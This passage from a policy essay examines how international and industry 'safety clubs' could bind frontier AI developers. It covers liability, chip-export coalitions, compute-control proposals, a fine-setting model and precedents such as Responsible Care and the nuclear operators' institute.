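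Insurance works less well for the worst disasters. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion a year, but if insurers will cover only the first $10 billion, the fair premium is $10 million a year. The developer would have to pay the rest until it went bankrupt, and after that the victims would bear the loss. The developer may therefore take more risk than it would if it had to pay for all the damage.

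The threat of lawsuits would still matter for common harms such as fraud or bad medical advice. Rich developers could pay for many of these harms from their own funds, so compulsory insurance would be harder on their smaller competitors. A home state could also limit what its AI companies would have to pay after an accident, as the US Congress did for nuclear power companies in 1957. But American courts can impose very large damages, so liability is another penalty that would be stronger with the United States in the club.

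### A club without the United States

The European Union, Britain, Japan, Canada and other allies together have a large market and control several essential steps in making chips. They would find it difficult to use either against American developers, because their own economies rely on American models, chips and cloud services. The US government might also treat a penalty on its companies as an attack on the country.

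In August 2025 President Trump threatened new tariffs and restrictions on American chip exports against countries with digital taxes or rules that he considered unfair to American technology companies. A club that penalised OpenAI could therefore end up short of chips itself. Large members might accept that risk for a rule they cared about deeply, but smaller ones would have strong reasons to make separate deals, as some countries did with the United States over hazardous waste.

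So far these governments have made requests. In September 2026, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission published a joint statement (President of the Republic of Finland, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, 2026). They called for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and enable verification. The statement contains no penalty for a company or country that ignores it.

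The signatories included Germany, Canada, Australia and the Netherlands. As Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India hadn't signed. Therefore, none of the home states of the leading developers or their closest challengers had signed.

Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Declaration on November 9, along with Bahrain, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Sierra Leone. Nine companies also signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. Google, Meta, SpaceX, the United States and China did not. In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to be able to shut down models under their control, including during training and internal use.

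The second promise covers models that a market ban would miss. But the declaration gives developers discretion over outside evaluation, which they are to support where it is appropriate and consistent with existing practice. Its signatories also plan a public repository of evaluation tools and test results. The repository would be useful for safety, but it gives companies no reason to join because outsiders could use it as freely as members. Like the September statement, the declaration includes no penalty.

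### A club led by the United States

The United States can put far more pressure on the leading developers than its allies can. In June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic switch off its newest models just by sending the company a letter. According to Mayer Brown, the letter covered even access by Anthropic's own foreign employees. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* adds that the government didn't publish the order. The EU would need a long investigation to do the same, and could do it only in its own market.

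The United States already leads a coalition, Pax Silica, that includes the most important chip suppliers. It launched the coalition in December 2025 to secure supplies of chips, critical minerals and AI models. By the summer of 2026, Pax Silica had 24 member countries, plus the European Union and Taiwan, according to Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea are members. If these governments agreed to sell advanced chips only to developers that followed safety rules, almost no developer outside China could stay at the frontier without complying.

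Pax Silica has no such rule, and the US official in charge, Jacob Helberg, doesn't seem to want one. At its June summit, he said that governments shouldn't approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction". Members can take part in shared investments, and the nonbinding framework encourages them to coordinate export controls. Bean supports the initiative but finds few tangible results so far. One is a pilot project to speed up trusted shipments through Panama, and the project's tracking data could also help catch chip smugglers.

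In November ten members signed a further agreement, the San Francisco Declaration, against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology. They were the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the United Arab Emirates and Britain (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration sets up five working groups but imposes no immediate trade restrictions (Radar Digital, 2026, *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security*).

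| Agreement | Members | Duties | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| September statement | 21 countries and the European Commission | None; it calls for testing, independent evaluation and incident reports | None |
| Paris Declaration | Nine states and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic | Disclosing risks; being able to shut models down; helping outside evaluators where appropriate | None |
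| Pax Silica | 24 countries, including the United States, plus the EU and Taiwan | Non-binding cooperation on supply chains and export controls | None for breaking safety rules |

Many governments have joined more than one of these initiatives. The Netherlands, Finland and Norway signed both safety texts and belong to Pax Silica. They have asked for safety rules through the texts and coordinate chip supplies through Pax Silica, but the United States would have to agree before they could combine the two.

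American politics may change that. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms, partly because voters worried about AI and data centres. The EU has renewed its push for a global agreement and hopes to work with the new Congress, though the president would still conduct the negotiations. For now, the White House relies on its voluntary accord with the leading companies.

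### Where China stands

A Western club would struggle to penalise Chinese developers. They have a huge market at home, and export controls already deny them the best chips, so the club has less left to take away. A ban on their products would also be hard to enforce when they publish their models' weights. A company in a member state could download the model and run it on its own computers, and the club would have to find and punish that company instead of the developer.

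China has its own AI framework for other countries to join. In August 2026 the US State Department drafted a letter warning 35 countries that they couldn't belong to both the US and Chinese camps, according to a Reuters story cited by Stanciuc. The letter was aimed at countries like Kazakhstan, which had joined Pax Silica in June and then China's framework. This competition helps a reluctant country bargain, because if one club threatens to exclude it over safety rules, it can ask the other for chips or models.

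China also affects what the United States would accept for its own companies. If Chinese models are three or four months behind and a safety rule delays every American release by six months, Chinese companies could take the lead, which would give the US government an easy argument against the rule. Export controls can help by keeping the gap wide enough for American developers to slow down without losing their lead, but they would have to slow Chinese developers considerably more than they have so far. The controls would then work less as a punishment than as protection for members, much as the ozone treaty's trade ban protected producers that cut their output.

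The alternative is for China to join. The Chinese and American governments could then require testing or delays from their own companies at the same time, so neither side would have to fear falling behind the other by following the rules.

### Two plans for controlling chips

Belfield would start with domestic rules. A company planning a very large training run would have to tell its government first, and later might need to submit a risk assessment or get approval. It would also have to protect its models from theft and let independent testers examine them before release. A company that refused could not assemble enough advanced chips for such a run.

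An international agency would then check that countries enforced these rules, and under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries that met its standards could import advanced chips. The plan includes a chip registry and random audits. Auditors could also send surprise cryptographic challenges to chips in a data centre, without learning what a company was computing. A late answer would suggest that a chip was busy with an undeclared training run.

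Losing access to chips would be a large enough penalty to bind any leading developer, since none could stay at the frontier without them. The plan's weak point is the United States, which would have to impose the rules on its own companies before it could credibly demand them of others. Belfield expects the institutions to take years or decades to build and thinks governments can build them step by step from existing export controls.

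The MIRI Technical Governance Team goes much further, proposing that the United States, China and the countries that control the chip supply chain agree to halt the development of superintelligence until somebody can build it safely. Members would gather their advanced chips in monitored clusters. Countries that stayed out would lose access to new chips and chip-making equipment, and members would ban imports of their AI services. Countries that joined could use the members' clusters for beneficial applications, and richer members would share the cost of monitoring.

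Members would also have to stop their citizens and companies from helping banned research anywhere, because a few experienced researchers could greatly help a project outside the agreement. If there was credible evidence that any country, member or not, was moving towards superintelligence, the others would respond first with sanctions, then with cyber operations and finally by seizing or disabling its hardware. A country that withdrew would have 12 months to help neutralise its clusters.

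The risk of retaliation is a serious objection to both plans, especially this one. A cyberattack on a data centre in a state with nuclear weapons could start a war. The MIRI Technical Governance Team cites the sanctions on North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as precedents. But North Korea, though poor and isolated, built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. The proposal depends heavily on the United States and China both being members, because few outsiders could then retaliate effectively.

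Evasion would become easier with time. If better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, a training run that needs 9,000 chips today would need 3,000 next year and 1,000 the year after. Smaller clusters are easier to smuggle and hide. Belfield accepts that the case for controlling chips would be much weaker if smaller or widely scattered clusters were enough for training. The MIRI plan would let officials lower the limits immediately in an emergency, and the lower limits would last 30 days unless the governing council objected. Each reduction would bring more ordinary computing under supervision.

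Both plans would also give a few governments control over a technology that every other country will need. Belfield proposes that a single partnership led by the United States eventually carry out frontier training, and argues that this would be more legitimate than leaving it to large companies or one nation. The partnership's smaller members would still depend on the state that supplied most of the chips. Countries that lost access to Anthropic's newest models in June would want a vote on who could cut off their chips, but the United States has shown little interest in giving them one.

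## Whether members would keep the rules

A penalty that gets a leading developer to join a safety club doesn't guarantee that the developer will follow the rules. It could join, collect the benefits and secretly skip a test. The club therefore has to make following the rules better for the developer than either staying out or joining and cheating in secret.

### How large a fine should be

The Effective Altruism Forum model mentioned at the start quantifies both conditions. Its author has no formal training in game theory, but the arithmetic is correct.

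Let V be what membership is worth to a developer before counting C, the cost of the rules. (In the earlier sum, V is B + A − L + T.) A cheat avoids C and also gains G, perhaps by releasing a model before its more careful rivals, but spends H on hiding what it did. The club fines a cheat F with probability *p*. It also makes mistakes, and fines an honest member with probability *q*. The developer can then expect V − C − *q*F from following the rules, V + G − H − *p*F from cheating, and nothing from staying out. Two inequalities follow:

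Joining: V − C > *q*F

Complying: (*p* − *q*)F > C + G − H

A larger fine encourages members to comply because cheats pay it more often than honest members do, but it discourages developers from joining because honest members are sometimes fined by mistake.

If the amounts in the model's example are read as euros, membership is worth €480 million and following the rules costs €200 million. Cheating brings in an extra €350 million and costs €100 million to hide. The club catches half of all cheats and wrongly fines 6 percent of honest members.

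| Fine | Gain from following the rules | Gain from cheating | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| €0.5 billion | €250 million | €480 million | Joins and cheats |
| €1.5 billion | €190 million | −€20 million | Joins and complies |
| €3 billion | €100 million | −€770 million | Joins and complies |
| €5 billion | −€20 million | −€1,770 million | Stays out |

Any fine between about €1.0 billion and €4.7 billion would deter cheating without driving honest developers away. But if the club caught only a quarter of cheats and wrongly fined 12 percent of honest members, no fine would achieve this. Deterring cheating would take a fine of at least €3.5 billion, and anything above €2.3 billion would drive honest developers away. More accurate inspections would solve this problem.

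The range is narrower for a leader because membership is worth less to it. With the original detection rates, membership has to be worth at least €61 million more than the rules cost to make up for the risk of a wrongful fine. Even without that risk, the leader in the three-developer example was worse off inside the club.

The model also assumes that the club can collect the fine. A developer that owes a voluntary club €1.5 billion can resign instead of paying, so the most the club can take is what the developer would lose by leaving. Here that loss is at most €480 million, and with a fine of that size the developer would still do better by cheating. Membership would have to be worth more than €1 billion for the threat of expulsion alone to deter cheating. A government can impose heavier fines because a developer can't escape a country's laws while still selling there.

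### What high compliance can hide

Countries keep most of the treaties they sign, even though few treaties punish violations. The legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes concluded that punishment rarely matters, and that breaches mostly come from vague wording or a lack of means to comply. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996) that most treaties require little more than countries would have done anyway, so high compliance may only mean that the rules are undemanding. The more a treaty changes what countries do, the more tempting it is to cheat, and the heavier the punishment needed to deter cheating. In the complying condition above, C and G both rise as the rules get stricter.

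Suppose five developers test their new models for 2, 4, 4, 6 and 8 weeks before release. If a club requires two weeks, all five can join and comply without testing any longer. If it requires six weeks, the developer that tests for two might stay out. One of the two that test for four weeks might join and cheat, while the other adds two weeks. Membership would then be four instead of five, and compliance 75 percent instead of 100, but only the stricter rule would have produced any extra testing.

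The same logic explains why clubs with wide membership tend to have mild rules, as they did in the climate models. In a later paper, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom suggested starting with the countries that want the most cooperation and admitting others over time, so that reluctant countries don't write the rules. This approach suits a club that can achieve something without the latecomers, so it suits a safety club less well if one careless developer can cause the accident that everyone else is trying to prevent.

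Their argument is hard to test, because nobody can observe what a country or company would have done without the rule. It also doesn't mean that low compliance is a good sign. Chayes and Chayes were surely right that some rules fail because nobody can tell what they require, and several of AI companies' promises are unclear in this way.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association started a programme called Responsible Care in 1989. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) describes it as a response to the industry's bad public image. In 1984, a gas leak at an American-owned pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution and running plants safely.

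Nash, who studied such codes, points out that companies can benefit from much of what a trade association does, such as lobbying, without joining. An association that adds duties for its members therefore risks losing them. She finds that associations have added such duties only in industries that the public sees as untrustworthy or inherently unsafe. The public may now see AI companies that way.

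For its first decade, Responsible Care relied mainly on members' own reports of their progress. It didn't require outside inspections or expel companies for poor results. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies, using the toxic releases that factories have to report to the government. Members reduced their pollution no faster than the others, and some evidence suggested they were slower. King and Lenox concluded that "effective industry self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions".

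Lenox gives several reasons for this kind of failure. When one plant has an accident, the public blames the whole industry, so a careless company bears only part of the consequences. The companies with the worst records also benefit most from a membership that signals good behaviour. Lenox and Nash later compared four industry programmes and found signs that a forestry programme with the power to expel members had avoided attracting the worst companies, while Responsible Care had not.

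Lenox told the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the whole industry had been getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. A member could therefore point to real improvements that had nothing to do with its membership. By then the association had replaced its codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

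In later work, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger estimated that joining raised a plant's pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside, but cut its accidents by roughly 70 percent. An explosion can destroy the owner's factory, while most of the harm from pollution falls on other people. If the estimates are right, members followed the advice that served their own interests and neglected the rest. An AI club without sanctions might similarly help its members prevent thefts and embarrassing failures but do little about risks that fall mainly on outsiders.

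### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission told the industry to set and police its own standards, and the power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) before the end of the year. Every company operating a nuclear power plant in the United States joined.

Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*, because another serious accident at any nuclear plant might have turned the public against all of them. Each operator therefore had a strong reason to want the others watched. But chemical companies shared a reputation too, and that didn't make Responsible Care work. INPO also had inspectors, the backing of a strong regulator, and an insurer that cared about its findings.

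Teams of experts, many on loan from other operators, visit each plant about every two years and grade it. INPO does not publish the grades, but it tells them to the chief executives of all the operators when they meet, so the head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses the plant endangers.

Embarrassment didn't always make members improve. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and shut the plant down. INPO then told the company's directors that the plan for reopening was inadequate, and the top executives soon left. INPO had much more influence once the regulator had stopped the plant from earning money.

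The operators' mutual insurer requires them to belong to INPO and considers its grades when setting premiums. Federal law also gives them a stake in one another's safety. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, and the maximum is more than $150 million for each reactor it runs. Leaving INPO has never been attractive, because an operator that left would have to find other insurance and explain itself to the regulator.

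In 1980, American reactors produced less than 60 percent of the electricity they could have. By the early 2000s they produced about 90 percent, and emergency shutdowns had become much rarer. INPO probably deserves some of the credit, but it is impossible to say how much, because the regulator had also tightened its own rules and every operator joined INPO, which left no non-members to compare with the members.

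The operators also had less to lose from cooperation than AI companies do. In the 1980s they mostly sold electricity in separate territories, so a company could admit its mistakes to another without losing customers to it. A plant that avoided breakdowns also earned more. An AI developer that delays a model may lose sales to the very companies that would be inspecting it. AI companies' reputations are also less closely tied together, since a customer alarmed by one company's model can switch to another's. A rival may even gain from an accident, unless it leads to rules for everyone.

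### The promises of 2023 and 2024

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight promises to the White House, and nine more companies had joined them by the next summer. The promises included testing models before release, sharing information about risks and protecting model weights from theft. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed about keeping those promises. The average score was 53 percent, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83.3 percent. The average for protecting weights was only 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

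A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise. The company may guard its weights well and say nothing, so as not to help thieves. A company can also publish an excellent policy and ignore it. The scores are better evidence that, two years after the promises, outsiders couldn't tell whether most of these companies were keeping one of the most important ones. The low scorers lost nothing except perhaps some reputation.

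At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made promises that look stricter. According to the law firm Freshfields, each company agreed to publish a safety framework defining the level at which a risk becomes intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the model's risks below that level. A rule like that could stop a leading developer from building or releasing its main product.

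The frameworks were due before a summit in France in February 2025. Journal of Cyber Policy's *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025) reports that, according to a watchdog group, most of the companies, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not done everything they promised. Compliance then improved. After four more companies had signed, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted 12 published policies among the 20 signatories. In late 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* still listed six signatories with no framework, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.AI. All five leading developers had published a framework.

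The leaders' better record fits the argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were already writing such policies before Seoul, so promising to publish one required little change. Each company also decides what counts as intolerable and can change its mind. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 allows the company to relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it says so publicly. That precaution is understandable in a race, but it means that one careless company could lead others to relax their own requirements.

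In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises, because it had released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing a detailed account of its safety tests. The company said it had kept its commitments. Although the complaint was clear, nobody had the authority to decide who was right.

### Audits under the White House Accord

The accord of September 2026 goes further by calling for outside scrutiny of each company. As Mascellino describes it, each company should have controls that monitor its models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment and keep the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team and an outside auditor should separately check that the controls work. An independent committee of the board should receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems.

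The six companies set deadlines at a December 3 meeting with the administration's AI task force. By December 31, they are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying only that each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet by then. Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

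An auditor with good access could find violations that no outsider could have detected under the earlier promises, such as a skipped test on a model that a company uses only internally. But the companies hire their own auditors, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient.

An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how serious this problem can be. Industrial plants there had to hire outside auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues found that the auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was above the limit. For some of the plants, the researchers then assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants cut their pollution.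 The AI companies' auditors will presumably be more prominent and have reputations to protect, but a club would still do well to choose and pay them itself.

The government can also examine some models directly. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that the Commerce Department had signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Such tests can show what a model can do, but not whether the company followed its own procedures while training it.

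The accord provides no penalty if an auditor finds a violation. It creates no new legal duties, and Trump called it "morally binding". A company might face a case for deceiving its customers if it falsely claimed to be following the accord, but not if it openly withdrew. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was only "a start", according to Basu.

Leaving the accord could still hurt a developer for political reasons. The government has shown that it can switch off a company's models or bar the company from military work. But the Pentagon banned Anthropic for refusing to loosen its restrictions, so developers can't assume that Washington will punish carelessness and reward caution. The threat of penalties will make companies follow safety rules only if they know that breaking those rules triggers the penalties.

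### The three companies' standards body

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic want an organisation of their own with more detailed rules. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*, reports that by mid-September they had been working together on safety for several weeks. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, compared this to aviation, where competitors have long cooperated on safety. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, reports that they hope to launch the organisation by early 2027 and that it would set standards for testing models before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

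The companies had first wanted a body with federal oversight. Li Jia (2026), summarising The Information's reporting for the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, writes that the White House drafted an order to create one, but the order stalled after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed the idea. The White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before the government got further involved.

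The plan would address several weaknesses of the earlier promises. Li says the body would define what counts as keeping the commitments companies have already made, which would help settle disputes like the one over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Certifying auditors could make it harder for a company to hire a lenient one. The planners are also discussing whether the body should test models itself, because some of them doubt the Commerce Department's testing centre has enough resources.

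The proposed body for AI companies is modelled on FINRA, the self-regulatory organisation for American stockbrokers. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members, fines them and can ban people from the business. Those powers work because federal law requires almost every firm that sells securities to the American public to belong. A broker that resigned to avoid a fine would have to close. FINRA also answers to a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which can overturn its decisions. The AI body would have neither compulsory membership nor a government agency above it, and Stan reports that nobody has set out what enforcement powers it would have.

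Membership is undecided too. Li reports that Meta and many developers of open-weight models are not expected to be among the first whose models the body evaluates, though its standards could apply to them later if their models become capable enough. A body with three like-minded founders may be able to agree on stricter rules than one that also has to satisfy Meta, but the founders would then be competing against companies that don't follow those rules. Some critics worry instead that the founders will write standards that keep smaller competitors out.

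### What a leader would lose by leaving

| Arrangement | Who checks | What a violator loses | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Mostly the members themselves | Nothing set | Access to the trade association |
| INPO | Visiting experts; a federal regulator | Standing with other operators; cheaper insurance | Insurance, and trouble with the regulator |
| Promises of 2023 and 2024 | Researchers and campaigners, from public documents | Some reputation | Some reputation |
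| White House Accord | Auditors the companies hire | Nothing set | The government's goodwill |
| Planned standards body | Certified auditors, perhaps its own testers | Undecided | Undecided |

None of the AI arrangements yet has a definite penalty that would still apply to a leading developer after it left. The Frontier Model Forum could withhold its information about attacks, which a leading developer would find useful but could do without. The EU's code of practice is stronger, because a company that abandons it still has to obey the law behind it.

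The planned standards body could rely on others to supply the penalty it lacks, as INPO did. Insurers could refuse to cover a developer that failed its audits, and banks and hospitals could require certification from any company whose models they buy. Customers that might be sued over a model's mistakes have reason to want certification. They would care less about the dangers of a model they never use, such as one a developer keeps for its own research.

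Congress could go further and require every developer of very capable models to belong, as it does with stockbrokers. Mascellino notes that the accord allows for turning its measures into law one day. A compulsory club could fine a leading developer more than the shared models and data are worth to it, because the developer couldn't resign and carry on as before. Under such a law, though, developers would follow the rules to stay in business, and the shared resources would hardly affect their decision.
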